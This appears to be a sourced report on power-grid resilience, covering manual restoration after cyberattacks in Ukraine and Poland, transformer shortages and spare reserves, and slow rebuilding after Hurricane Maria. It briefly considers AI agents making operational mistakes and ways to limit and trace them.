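Staff would work 12-hour shifts at substations that often have a cot or two but no food, water or toilet. Heavy traffic could make the substations hard to reach, and one utility had arranged for helicopters. Another utility pointed out that a supplier's fuel trucks might be stuck behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

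Running the grid by hand gets harder as it grows. Without live readings, operators lose the software that estimates the state of the whole grid and checks whether it could withstand losing another line. Some utilities would therefore keep their islands separate for longer, so that a mistake in one could not black out the others.

These eight utilities were probably better prepared than most, because FERC looked for utilities with experience of severe events. FERC also relied on documents, interviews and site visits, which are weaker evidence than a real restart. Most of the eight had never practised a restart without remote control.

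### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian distribution companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers and transformers were intact and the companies still had people who knew how to operate them.

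Restoring remote control took far longer than restoring power. More than two months later, the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations", NDTV reported. Customers had electricity, but the companies were less able to respond quickly to new problems.

The December 2016 attack affected a single transmission substation near Kyiv. It cut off 200 MW around midnight, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, according to International Business Times' *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Staff switched the equipment to manual, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and a quarter, the head of the national grid company said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). Having only one site to restore probably shortened the outage, but two events are too few to rule out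 other reasons.

### From 30 sites to 3,000

The time needed to visit every site follows the same formula as relighting homes after a gas outage:

T = N × t / C

where N is the number of sites, t is the hours a crew needs at each one, including the drive, and C is the number of crews. Kyivoblenergo's three hours for 30 substations would fit ten crews that each took an hour per site. Those two figures are assumptions, but they give a starting point for larger networks.

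| Sites | Crews | Time, working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 hours |
| 3,000 | 10 | 300 hours, or 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 hours |

The estimate for 3,000 sites is probably too low, because the substation batteries would run down after about eight hours, when 100 crews would have reached only 800 sites. Many of the other 2,200 might then need a portable generator first. But a utility doesn't need to visit every site to restore power to most customers. If 300 substations supplied most of the demand, 100 crews could reach them in three hours.

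Someone may also have to stay at a site after the breakers are closed, because operators in the control room can't see the voltage there. With 12-hour shifts, keeping one person at each site takes 60 people for 30 sites and 6,000 for 3,000, not counting cover for days off. A utility might manage this for a night by calling in everyone it employs, but it could not keep it up for two months.

If an AI agent mistakenly opened breakers at 3,000 sites but the remote control system still worked, operators could take away its access and close the breakers in steps from the control room. They would need to send crews if the agent had also disabled the controllers, for instance by installing faulty software at every site. Limiting how many sites an agent can update in a day would therefore make it much more likely that the available crews could handle the recovery.

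### Norsk Hydro's factories and the Colonial Pipeline

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019 and told its plants to work manually. According to the company's updates that month, its power stations and alumina refineries ran normally, and its smelters kept up production with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes ran at about half capacity in the first days and at 70–80% after a week, though its building systems unit had almost stopped. Hydro estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $65 million to $75 million) for the first half of 2019.

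The difference between the divisions probably comes from how much information each job needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every hour, whereas workers at a pressing plant need the shape, length and alloy for each customer's order. Even if they can run the press by hand, they can't fill an order without those details. The smelters also kept their electricity, and a power cut like the one at the Portland smelter would probably have harmed them far more than the loss of the office network did.

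Managers shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast, on 7 May 2021. Ransomware had reached the company's business computers, and they could not be sure that the pipeline's control system was safe. The pipes and pumps were intact, so most of the five-day shutdown went into establishing what was safe to use. The company began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May and was delivering to all its markets the next day, though some filling stations stayed empty for longer.

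Colonial ran some sections by hand during the shutdown. Running the whole pipeline this way would have been much harder than closing breakers one at a time, because the liquid in its roughly 5,500 miles of pipe is connected. Pumping against a closed valve can raise the pressure dangerously, so staff at distant stations have to act in the right order. They also have to know where a batch of petrol ends and a batch of diesel begins. In 2022 PHMSA, the pipeline safety regulator, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the fuel shortages.

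### Poland's lost controllers in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms lost contact with their local grid companies. An attack had made the farms' remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a substation and the control room, unusable, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The farms kept generating because they did not need outside commands. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, according to CERT Polska.

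In two cases the attack also disabled protection and control relays, so a farm could have been generating with less protection against a short circuit. A site that keeps running after losing its controllers may therefore be unsafe to leave running, and someone has to check which relays still work.

The Record reported that the security company Dragos described some of the equipment as disabled "beyond repair". This counts as physical damage even though nothing burnt or broke. CERT Polska does not describe how or when the farms replaced their controllers. In general, technicians have to install a new unit or reload its software, enter the site's settings and test every signal with the grid company. If each site took two days, five crews would need 12 days for 30 farms, and 50 crews would need 120 days for 3,000. The work would take longer if the manufacturer had too few units in stock.

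Recovery was much faster at a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment at about 7 a.m., and that staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the affected controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity. One other controller never started again, even after a factory reset.

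The plant's staff restored operations before they knew what had happened. Maintenance was under way, and they first blamed a contractor's engineers. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the plant reported the event only for information. The resets had erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months. Staff could also mistake an AI agent's error for a contractor's and erase the evidence in a hurried reset. If they then restored the agent's access, it might repeat the mistake. A separate record of every command would let them restore service quickly and still have the evidence to find the cause.

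### Whether automation wears the skill away

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. This forecast is plausible because automation can reduce both the number of people who could take over and the practice they get. More training would fix only the lack of practice.

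Staffing can decline before automation is ready to replace workers. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) argues that if employers or governments expect automation soon, they may stop training people for work that still needs them. Price's example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people now learn. When unemployment claims surged in 2020, American states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep their benefits systems running. Retired workers can fill such a gap for a while, but a utility could not rely on them a generation later.

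Staff who used ordinary remote control already lacked practice at working without it. The few utilities in FERC's study that had rehearsed a restart without remote control found that staff needed regular training for unfamiliar jobs, such as taking readings at a substation. The study did not compare their skills with those of earlier crews, so it can't show how much ability had been lost to automation.

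In a more direct test from aviation, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If grid operators are similar, a crew might still close a breaker correctly after years of automation, but control-room staff might struggle to work out from phone calls which breaker to close. That would be a reason to concentrate drills on the control room, although the study was small and flying differs from running a grid.

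On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The uses reported so far include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and finding trees that threaten power lines. None of these replaces the crews that operate breakers. The regulator warned of a "growing dependency", but a list of AI uses can't show whether staff could still manage without them.

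The evidence is therefore stronger for a shortage of people and practice than for a measured loss of skill caused by AI. That shortage is worth planning for because recent official advice assumes manual operation could last a long time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA, the American infrastructure security agency, advised operators in May 2026 to prepare to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing failed systems or switching to manual operation. CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart published joint guidance in July on isolating vital systems.

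Most utilities could not staff thousands of sites for that long, so they would have to decide in advance which to run by hand and which to leave unattended or switched off. Price proposes a reserve of trained workers for essential jobs. The reserve would help most if its members regularly practised on the equipment they might have to operate. FERC suggests that utilities rehearse on their existing training simulators with the remote controls switched off. A utility could also send crews to a sample of substations and time them, which would replace the assumed hour per site with a measured time.

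## Replacing large transformers and the stock of spares

When a control system fails, staff can often keep the power on by operating equipment on site, but a large transformer that has burnt out has to be replaced. An American utility without a spare typically waits more than two years for delivery. Whether customers lose power in the meantime depends mostly on whether electricity can reach them by another route.

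### Inside a large transformer

A transformer has copper windings around a shared iron core. Alternating current in one winding creates a changing magnetic flux in the core, which produces a voltage in the other. The two voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

If the 275,000-volt winding has 1,000 turns, for example, a 66,000-volt winding needs 240.

The core is a stack of thousands of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that magnetic flux passes with little loss. Paper insulates the copper turns from one another. The core and windings stand in a steel tank full of oil, which adds insulation and carries heat to radiators outside. Insulated conductors called bushings carry the current through the tank wall. Many transformers have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage by changing the number of turns in use.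 The largest units weigh 200 to 400 tonnes.

### How transformers fail

The insulating paper around a transformer's windings usually limits its life, because replacing the paper means taking the windings apart. Heat and moisture make the paper brittle. When a short circuit elsewhere on the grid shakes the windings, brittle paper can tear and let current jump between turns. Years of overheating did most of the damage in such a failure, even though the short circuit appears to be the cause. Overvoltage or a failed cooling pump can also ruin a transformer whose paper is still sound.

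A bushing is easier to replace than a winding, but its failure can destroy the whole transformer. This happened on 20 March 2025 at North Hyde, a substation in west London that supplies part of Heathrow Airport. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, moisture had most likely entered a high-voltage bushing and caused a short circuit, which ignited the oil. Relays disconnected the transformer as intended, in about 110 milliseconds, but the fire had enough oil and heat to continue without electricity.

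The owner, National Grid's British transmission company, had an early warning. An oil sample taken from the bushing in July 2018 showed a moisture level that, under the company's own guidance, indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Staff recorded the reading, but nobody acted on it.

National Grid also postponed the transformer's basic maintenance several times. In 2021 it gave priority to riskier work, in 2022 a neighbouring transformer had a problem, and in 2024 a defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service. An AI agent that scheduled maintenance could make the same series of individually sensible choices unless it had a firm limit on the total delay. The maintenance might not have prevented the fire, because it didn't include sampling the bushings' oil, but NESO thinks staff could have taken samples at the same time.

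The transformer dated from 1968, yet it scored only 12.7 out of 100 on National Grid's measure of ageing, where 100 means end of life. The score left out the bushings because they are replaceable. It was a poor guide to the chance of a fire, though it may have been a fair estimate of how long the windings would last.

Such fires are rare, and most failed transformers do not burn. National Grid has about 805 transformers, and its last fire in a transformer of this type in normal service was in 2013. One fire in 12 years is about one for every 10,000 years of transformer operation, though a single interval gives only a rough estimate.

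### Rerouting power around North Hyde

North Hyde had three transformers, two in use and one on standby. When a bushing failed and the first transformer caught fire at 23:21, the standby unit took over automatically and no customer lost power. But the second working transformer stood next to the fire. Heat damaged the cabinet that held its control wiring, and pieces of the exploding bushing probably hit one of its own bushings. It tripped at 23:49. The standby unit was more than 30 metres away and undamaged, but it shared a circuit with the second transformer, so it lost its supply too, and 71,655 customers lost power.

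The local distribution company restored about 42,000 of them within an hour by switching them to other supplies. Smoke and the risk of electric arcs kept part of the site off until the morning, when the company brought power in from Iver, a neighbouring substation. All its household customers had power again by 12:24, about twelve and a half hours after losing it. The undamaged transformer returned to service early the next day. Firefighters did not finish until 26 March, but nobody had to wait for a new transformer to get power back.

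Heathrow had three separate supply points, but losing one shut down systems that the airport needed to operate. The airport had expected that rearranging its internal network by hand would take 10 to 12 hours. Staff restored power to all its main substations in about six and a half hours, but the airport stayed closed for most of the day while they restarted and checked its systems. Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports more than 1,300 cancelled flights. The airport was back to normal on 22 March, according to NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025).

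Rerouting worked because nearby substations had enough spare capacity and suitable lines. It also used up some of that capacity, so a second failure could have caused a longer outage. A substation at the end of a single line may have no alternative, and a large factory may need more power than the local network can bring in. A power station usually can't deliver its output without its generator step-up transformer. If other stations can replace that output, customers may not notice, but the station may earn nothing until the new transformer arrives.

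Separating the equipment would have made the outage less likely. National Grid's current standards call for distance or a fire barrier between oil-filled units, but the two older transformers stood too close together even for a barrier. The company had instead installed a fire suppression system, which was out of order by 2022 and had still not been repaired. National Grid believes a working system would probably not have stopped such an explosive failure, and NESO could not establish what difference it would have made.

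### Why factories cannot simply make another one

A replacement must match the site's voltages and have a similar impedance, or opposition to alternating current. Two transformers of the same rating, connected side by side, share the load in inverse proportion to their impedances. If the old one has an impedance of 10% and the new one 15%, the old one carries 60% of the total. At a load of 1.8 times the rating of one transformer, the old one would be 8% overloaded while the new one ran at 72% of its rating. The new unit also has to fit the foundation, the connections and the height of the existing lines.

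Utilities therefore usually order custom designs. *Transformer troubles* (Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske) reports that American utilities often ask for even smaller components to be customised, which further limits factory output. Some of this variety is probably habit rather than necessity, because utilities could adopt common designs for new substations, though existing sites are harder to standardise.

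Once the buyer has approved the design, skilled workers wind the coils, stack the core and dry the paper insulation under vacuum, because leftover moisture shortens its life. The factory then tests the finished transformer at voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart and rebuild a winding.

A large transformer usually travels without its oil and bushings but can still weigh hundreds of tonnes. It may need a special rail wagon or a trailer with dozens of axles, and engineers have to check every bridge on the route. At the site, crews fit the bushings and radiators, remove moisture, fill the tank with oil and test everything again. This work takes weeks even if the foundation is ready.

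Factories are also short of materials and people. Thomas and colleagues name only one American supplier of the core steel, and manufacturers told them that a lack of specialist workers was a main reason they were not raising output. *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (Behr, 2022) reports that the United States had only eight manufacturers of high-voltage transformers in 2022. Bushings have become scarce too. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) gives their lead time as two years, so even a repairable transformer may be out of service for a long time if its owner has no spare bushing.

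### Lead times since 2021

Most of the published lead times come from one research firm, Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, covers 2021 to 2024, and POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports the firm's survey for 2025. For 2026, pv magazine cites analysts at the consultancy PwC, and the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives an average lead time.

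| Period | Lead time in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | About 120 weeks on average, and 80 to 210 for large units |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks, or 144 for generator step-up transformers |
| 2026 | About 130 weeks (2.5 years) on average, and up to four years for high-capacity units |

These averages are uncertain. Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, also for Wood Mackenzie, gives about 150 weeks for power and step-up transformers in 2024. In a draft of *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, presumed that 120 weeks was the longest wait rather than the average. That is hard to reconcile with Chopra and Boucher, who call 120 weeks an average and give a range of up to 210 weeks. According to a study from Johns Hopkins University,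 waits have grown from about six months to more than two years since 2022. Its starting point is half of Wood Mackenzie's figure for 2021, perhaps because it covers a different mix of transformers.

The sources nevertheless agree that the current wait is more than two years. Four years is better treated as the upper end, since *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) had already reported waits that long in August 2025. Some utilities order five years ahead, according to *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026), but that reflects how early they plan rather than how long a factory needs.

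Much of the wait is probably time in a queue. If a factory could design, build and deliver a transformer in 50 weeks in 2021, and the work has not become much slower, at least 78 of the 128 weeks in 2025 were spent waiting for a production slot. A utility with a wrecked transformer might therefore get a new one within a year or so if another customer gave up a slot. pv magazine reports that some developers already pay a premium for slots before they have chosen a site, so such a trade is possible. But it would shift the delay to the other customer, and it would help much less if a hundred utilities needed slots at once.

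Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. He has an interest in saying so, and his estimate counts only the time after the buyer approves the engineering drawings. He may still be partly right, because an average wait does not show how quickly a determined buyer could find a factory with a free slot, and in an emergency a utility might accept a supplier it would normally reject.

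### Demand, imports and new factories

Thomas and colleagues estimate that American demand has risen by 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers since 2019. Electricity consumption grew by only about 7% from 2020. Transformer demand can grow much faster than consumption because it also depends on new connections. Each new solar farm, battery site or data centre needs its own transformers, even if it replaces an older power station or factory somewhere else. Utilities are also replacing old units, many of which have passed their design life of 35 to 40 years.

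Imports supply about 80% of America's power transformers. Mexico accounts for 34% of the value of all transformer imports, including small ones, according to the Climate Leadership Council. A transformer from Mexico can come overland, which is an advantage for such a heavy load. But a trade dispute, or a disaster in another country that relies on the same factories, could lengthen the wait for a replacement.

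Manufacturers have been slow to expand because a new factory can take decades to pay for itself and demand might fall before then, but they are now adding capacity. POWER lists a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia, due by 2028, which is set to be the country's largest for large power transformers, and a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina, which should start production in early 2027. Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, describes a Mississippi factory for transformers of 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230,000 volts, a range that includes some large power transformers but none for the highest-voltage lines.

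Forecasts differ on how far this will ease the shortage. Wood Mackenzie expected the American shortfall in power transformers to shrink from 30% in 2025 to 5% by 2030, and the shortfall in step-up transformers from 47% to 14%, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. The Johns Hopkins study, published in November 2026, forecasts a transformer shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25% if a trade disruption also cuts off materials, according to Tuddenham (2026), *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. If demand grows only modestly, transformer supply would be sufficient. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on data centres, which could account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortage.

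A long shortage may also cause more failures. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Yury Dvorkin, the study's lead author, says that old transformers fail more often when utilities keep them past their service life. This is plausible, although North Hyde shows that a neglected part can matter more than age.

### How many spares a fleet needs

If each transformer has the same chance of failing and failures are independent, the average number awaiting replacement is

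n = N × λ × L

where N is the number of transformers in service, λ is the share that fail beyond repair each year and L is the lead time in years. With 500 transformers and an assumed failure rate of 1% a year, five fail each year. At a lead time of 50 weeks, about five are awaiting replacement at any time. At 128 weeks, the number is about 12, although transformers are failing no more often than before.

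A utility that stocked only the average number of spares needed would often run out, because failures are unevenly spaced in time. Under the same assumptions, the number of transformers awaiting replacement follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events occur in a given time. The utility can use this distribution to calculate the stock that would cover every loss at least 95% of the time.

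| Lead time | Average number awaiting replacement | Spares needed for 95% cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 4.8 | 9 |
| 128 weeks | 12.3 | 18 |
| Four years | 20 | 28 |

The table assumes that any spare fits any site. If the 500 transformers instead fell into ten groups of 50, with no spares interchangeable between groups, each group would need three spares for the same 95% cover at a lead time of 128 weeks. That makes 30 spares in total instead of 18. Standard designs would therefore save money even if they did not shorten the lead time. Sharing spares between utilities would help for the same reason, since a company with 50 similar transformers needs proportionately more spares than a large pool.

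The failure rate matters as much as the lead time. Surveys of utilities have usually found major failures in about 0.5 to 1% of large transformers a year, and engineers can repair some of those. Assuming that 1% need replacing each year is therefore slightly cautious for a healthy fleet. If an AI agent's wrong cooling setting raised the rate to 3%, about 37 transformers would be waiting for replacement at a lead time of 128 weeks. The owner might take years to connect the failures with the setting.

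### When one cause breaks many

The calculation fails if one cause destroys many transformers at once. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and would wreck 100 of the 500. It adds only one failure a year to the long-run average, raising the average number awaiting replacement from about 12 to 15. A planner who looked only at that average might buy a few more spares. But if the event happened, about 12 units from a stock of 18 would already be in use, leaving about six for 100 sites.

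The other 94 sites would also face a longer lead time, because they would all be ordering at once. If manufacturers could free 40 production slots a year for them, the last transformer would arrive more than two years after the first. Solar storms are the best-known natural cause that could affect so many transformers, though they would probably destroy only a small fraction of them. Attacks in Ukraine have shown that war can destroy transformers on a large scale.

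In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. Crews could repair the transformers on site, so the substation was working again in about four weeks. If all 17 had needed new windings, the repairs would probably have taken many months. When one cause damages transformers at many sites, recovery time therefore depends more on how many are beyond repair than on how many are damaged.

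Losing several transformers in one area is also worse than losing the same number far apart. North Hyde could draw power from Iver. If the same cause had disabled Iver, the distribution company would have had fewer ways to restore supply, and some customers might have had to take turns receiving the remaining power.

### Sharing agreements and the trial of 2012

American utilities share spares in several ways. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned electric utilities, set up the Spare Transformer Equipment Program in 2006, and more than 50 utilities have joined. Each commits to hold a certain number of spares and to sell them to any member that suffers a triggering event, which requires both a terrorist attack on a substation and a presidential declaration of emergency. No known event has met that test.

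The trigger is so narrow that the agreement would not apply to a solar storm, a flood or an AI agent's mistake, however many transformers it destroyed. Members could still sell spares voluntarily, but they might be reluctant if they feared the same cause would affect them next.

Later schemes cover more kinds of disaster. Grid Assurance, a company that several large utilities founded in the mid-2010s, buys spare transformers and stores them in warehouses. Subscribers pay a fee for the right to buy one after an attack or a natural disaster. RESTORE, a mutual-aid agreement that began among utilities in the south-east, commits its members to sell one another equipment after similar events. SpareConnect only helps utilities find out who has a suitable spare, and nobody has to sell. The schemes keep most details of their stocks confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many simultaneous losses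 they could cover.

A spare is much more useful if crews can move it quickly. In March 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security, the research institute EPRI, the manufacturer ABB and the utility CenterPoint Energy tested a transformer designed for this. It consisted of three single-phase units, each light enough to travel by road. Crews took them from St Louis to Houston, installed them in a 345,000-volt substation and had them running in less than a week.

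The trial showed that transport and installation do not have to take months. But it was a planned exercise at one site with clear roads, and the transformer already existed. Installation would take longer after a hurricane, or if dozens of substations needed the same crews and trailers at once. The design would also help only at sites with suitable voltages.

### The case for a national reserve

In 2015 Congress asked the Department of Energy to plan a strategic transformer reserve. The department's 2017 report favoured building on the industry's own schemes over creating a separate federal stockpile. The question matters more now because the lead time has more than doubled since then.

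One argument for public funding is that utilities are likely to buy too few spares on their own. The National Academies found that investment decisions based on economic efficiency and standard reliability measures typically give too little attention to resilience. A spare that sits unused for 30 years looks wasteful, and the utility that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, because customers and neighbouring utilities also gain from a faster recovery. Each utility may also hope to borrow spares from the others, but they cannot all do so after the same disaster.

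Cost is a serious objection to holding spares, but probably not a decisive one. At an assumed $10 million each, the 18 spares in the example would cost $180 million, or $360,000 for each transformer in service. That is a modest added expense if the spares prevent a long outage in a city, but poor value if utilities can nearly always reroute the power.

Custom designs are a stronger objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid* argues that large transformers are too expensive and customised for utilities to store in meaningful numbers, and that a unit built for one high-voltage system would rarely fit another without trouble. The 2012 trial suggests that a reserve could partly solve this by holding lighter units that work at several common voltages. Some loss of efficiency would be acceptable because a temporary replacement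 does not have to be ideal. Owners of unusual sites would still need their own spares.

If a government bought 50 transformers now, it would take 50 factory slots from utilities and data centres that need them immediately, then keep the units in storage while others waited for connections. Buying a few each year as the new factories open would do less harm, but the reserve would be small for most of the coming decade. Utilities could also rotate the stock by using the oldest spares in new substations and ordering replacements for the reserve, so that fewer transformers grow old without being used. Alternatively, a government could promise to buy unsold transformers if demand fell, which would reduce the risk that makes manufacturers reluctant to expand.

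A small reserve therefore seems worth building gradually, starting with spares for sites where losing a transformer would cut off many people and the power has no other route. In the meantime, utilities can take cheaper steps, such as keeping spare bushings, separating transformers that stand close together and checking in advance whether a replacement could cross the bridges on the way to each site.

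## Rebuilding after mass destruction in Puerto Rico and Ukraine

The longest blackout in American history followed Hurricane Maria in September 2017. Utilities can wait years for large transformers, but Puerto Rico's recovery was slow because it needed tens of thousands of new poles and had too few people to put them up. In Ukraine, Russian attacks damaged about half of the available generating capacity in the winter of 2025–26, and the country got through by patching equipment, importing electricity and rationing it.

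### What Hurricane Maria broke

Most of Puerto Rico's power stations are in the south and most of its people live in the north, so supply depends on long lines over the mountains. All 1.57 million customers lost power when Maria struck on 20 September, according to EIA's *Puerto Rico's electricity service is slow to return after Hurricane Maria* (2017).

The power stations survived the storm fairly well. Hosein (2025), in *Powerless*, reports that four were running again between 25 September and 5 October. But the storm brought down or damaged about 80% of the overhead transmission lines and set off some 40,000 landslides. It also damaged at least 10% of the half a million or more poles in the local networks, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier hurricanes elsewhere. The utility, PREPA, never produced an exact count. Hosein also repeats a claim that 80% of all utility poles fell, which would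 be some 400,000. That is hard to reconcile with a repair contract that involved about 60,000 poles, according to ENR's *Puerto Rico Grid Restoration Plagued by Historic Problems, New Challenges*.

PREPA's faster recovery from an earlier storm shows how much the physical damage mattered. Hurricane Irma passed north of the island on 6 September and did much less damage, but still cut off nearly 900,000 customers. By 19 September PREPA had reconnected all but about 63,000 of the customers it served, although it was already insolvent and was working in the same mountains.

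### Eleven months of reconnection

The 2017 figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Situation Report October 19, 2017* (2017) and two later bulletins, *Hurricanes Maria & Irma November 6 Event Summary* (2017) and *Hurricanes Maria and Irma Event Summary December 27, 2017* (2017). The 2018 figures come from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

| Date | Restored | Measured by |
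|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2017 | 22% | Peak load |
| 6 November | 42% | Peak load |
| 27 December | 70% | Peak load |
| 3 January 2018 | 58% | Customers |
| 31 January | 71% | Customers |
| 28 February | 88% | Customers |
| 31 March | 95% | Customers |
| 30 April | 98% | Customers |
| 31 May | 99.3% | Customers |
| 30 June | 99.9% | Customers |
| 31 July | 99.98% | Customers |
| 15 August | 100% | Customers |

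The apparent drop around New Year comes from a change of measure. PREPA could not estimate how many customers had power until January, so the earlier figures compare peak demand on the grid with its normal level. Large users had probably regained power before many homes did. The customer figures leave out buildings too damaged to receive electricity safely.

The last customers to regain power after Hurricane Maria were two families in the mountains of Ponce, according to Hoyos (2018) in *Nearly 1 year after Hurricane Maria, 100 percent of customers have power*. They waited about 328 days, or nearly eleven months. The average wait was 84 days, according to the Government of Puerto Rico's *Grid Modernization for Puerto Rico*, so the eleven-month figure applies only to the last customers reconnected.

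### Late crews, missing parts and difficult ground

The repair workforce grew slowly. GAO lists about 1,800 lineworkers in early November and 5,950 at the peak in early February, four and a half months after the storm. PREPA's chief executive had declined to call on other utilities because he doubted PREPA could repay them. PREPA instead gave a $300 million contract to Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two employees when Maria struck, then cancelled the contract after an outcry. PREPA asked the other utilities for help on 31 October, but their lineworkers do not appear in the weekly counts until February. The Army Corps of Engineers, which led the federal repairs, had never done such a job after a domestic disaster and had no suitable contract ready.

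Parts also arrived late. By mid-January 2018, Puerto Rico had received nearly 12,000 of the almost 31,000 poles on order but only 412 of more than 6,000 transformers, according to AP's *More equipment crews head to Puerto Rico for power boost*. Most of the transformers were presumably small units for local networks. Puerto Rico's equipment was about 44 years old on average, so factories had to make some parts specially. Texas and Florida were also buying materials after their own hurricanes. Officials then found some of the missing items in a PREPA warehouse they had overlooked. In March, more than 7,000 poles were still on their way, according to CNN's *200 million in supplies heading to Puerto Rico*.

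Crew counts roughly show how much harder the last homes were to reconnect. Crews reconnected about 11 customers per lineworker per week in January and February, but only about two in May. Ferris (2018), in *Puerto Rico's grid recovery, by the numbers*, quotes a Corps spokesman who said in February that most of the remaining work needed helicopters and long journeys to remote sites.

PREPA's bankruptcy worsened the damage as well as delaying the repairs. The utility had about $9 billion of debt and had cancelled its tree-cutting programme, which federal officials told GAO contributed to the destruction of the lines. However, insolvency and an island location don't by themselves lead to an eleven-month outage. The utility in the US Virgin Islands was also insolvent and lost more than 90% of its overhead lines to the same two hurricanes, yet it reconnected all eligible customers in about five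 months. By early November it had more than 500 outside lineworkers for roughly 55,000 customers, at least seven times as many per customer as Puerto Rico had.

Some repairs were only patches. Crews left weak poles and towers standing if they could still carry a line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico—Status of Electric Power Recovery* (2018). This restored power sooner but left more work for later and a grid that another storm could easily break.

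### The ice storm of 1998

Freezing rain in January 1998 cut power to almost as many customers in Québec as Maria did in Puerto Rico, and the utility reconnected them within about a month. Hydro-Québec counted 1,393,000 customers without power on 10 January, 380,000 on 13 January and 256,000 on 17 January. The National Academies put full restoration at four weeks in Québec and three in northern New York and New England. Lagadec (2021) reports in *Ice Storm in Quebec* that restoring the whole network to working order took five weeks.

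Hydro-Québec replaced 1,500 towers, 17,000 poles and 4,500 transformers after the ice storm, according to its *Twenty years ago, Québec was battered by an ice storm* (2018). Its timeline lists 24,000 fallen poles, while Lagadec reports 26,000.

Help arrived much sooner than in Puerto Rico. American tree trimmers came on 7 January, while the rain was still falling, and 1,250 American lineworkers followed on 10 January, the day it stopped. Hydro-Québec had 1,500 people available and judged early that it needed 4,000.

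The utility also worked around shortages of parts. In four weeks it used twice as many bolts as the whole province normally used in a year, and some items ran out across North America. Crews stripped parts from fallen lines, and engineers listed non-standard parts that could be used instead. Hydro-Québec gave its key suppliers the same priority for reconnection as hospitals so that the suppliers could keep making what the crews needed. It also built a temporary high-voltage line for the Montréal area in two weeks, which would normally take three or four months.

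### A simple model of repair time

Crews can work on the lines while a factory makes the slowest part, so the slower of the two decides when power returns:

T = max(W / C, P)

W is the total repair work in worker-weeks, C is the number of workers, and P is the longest wait for any part that supply depends on. If the number of workers changes from week to week, the first term becomes the time until the weekly worker counts add up to W. The formula slightly underestimates the recovery time, because someone still has to install the last part after it arrives.

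If 4,000 people replaced 17,000 to 24,000 poles in four weeks after the ice storm, each averaged 1.1 to 1.5 poles a week, along with the associated towers and wires. At that pace, work on Puerto Rico's damaged poles, which numbered at least 50,000, would take 33,000 to 47,000 worker-weeks. The table applies this pace to GAO's crew counts, and to an assumed 1,000 lineworkers for the weeks before the counts begin.

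| Assumption | Time to reconnect 95% of customers |
|---|---|
| Québec's pace, with 5,950 lineworkers from the first day | 6 to 8 weeks |
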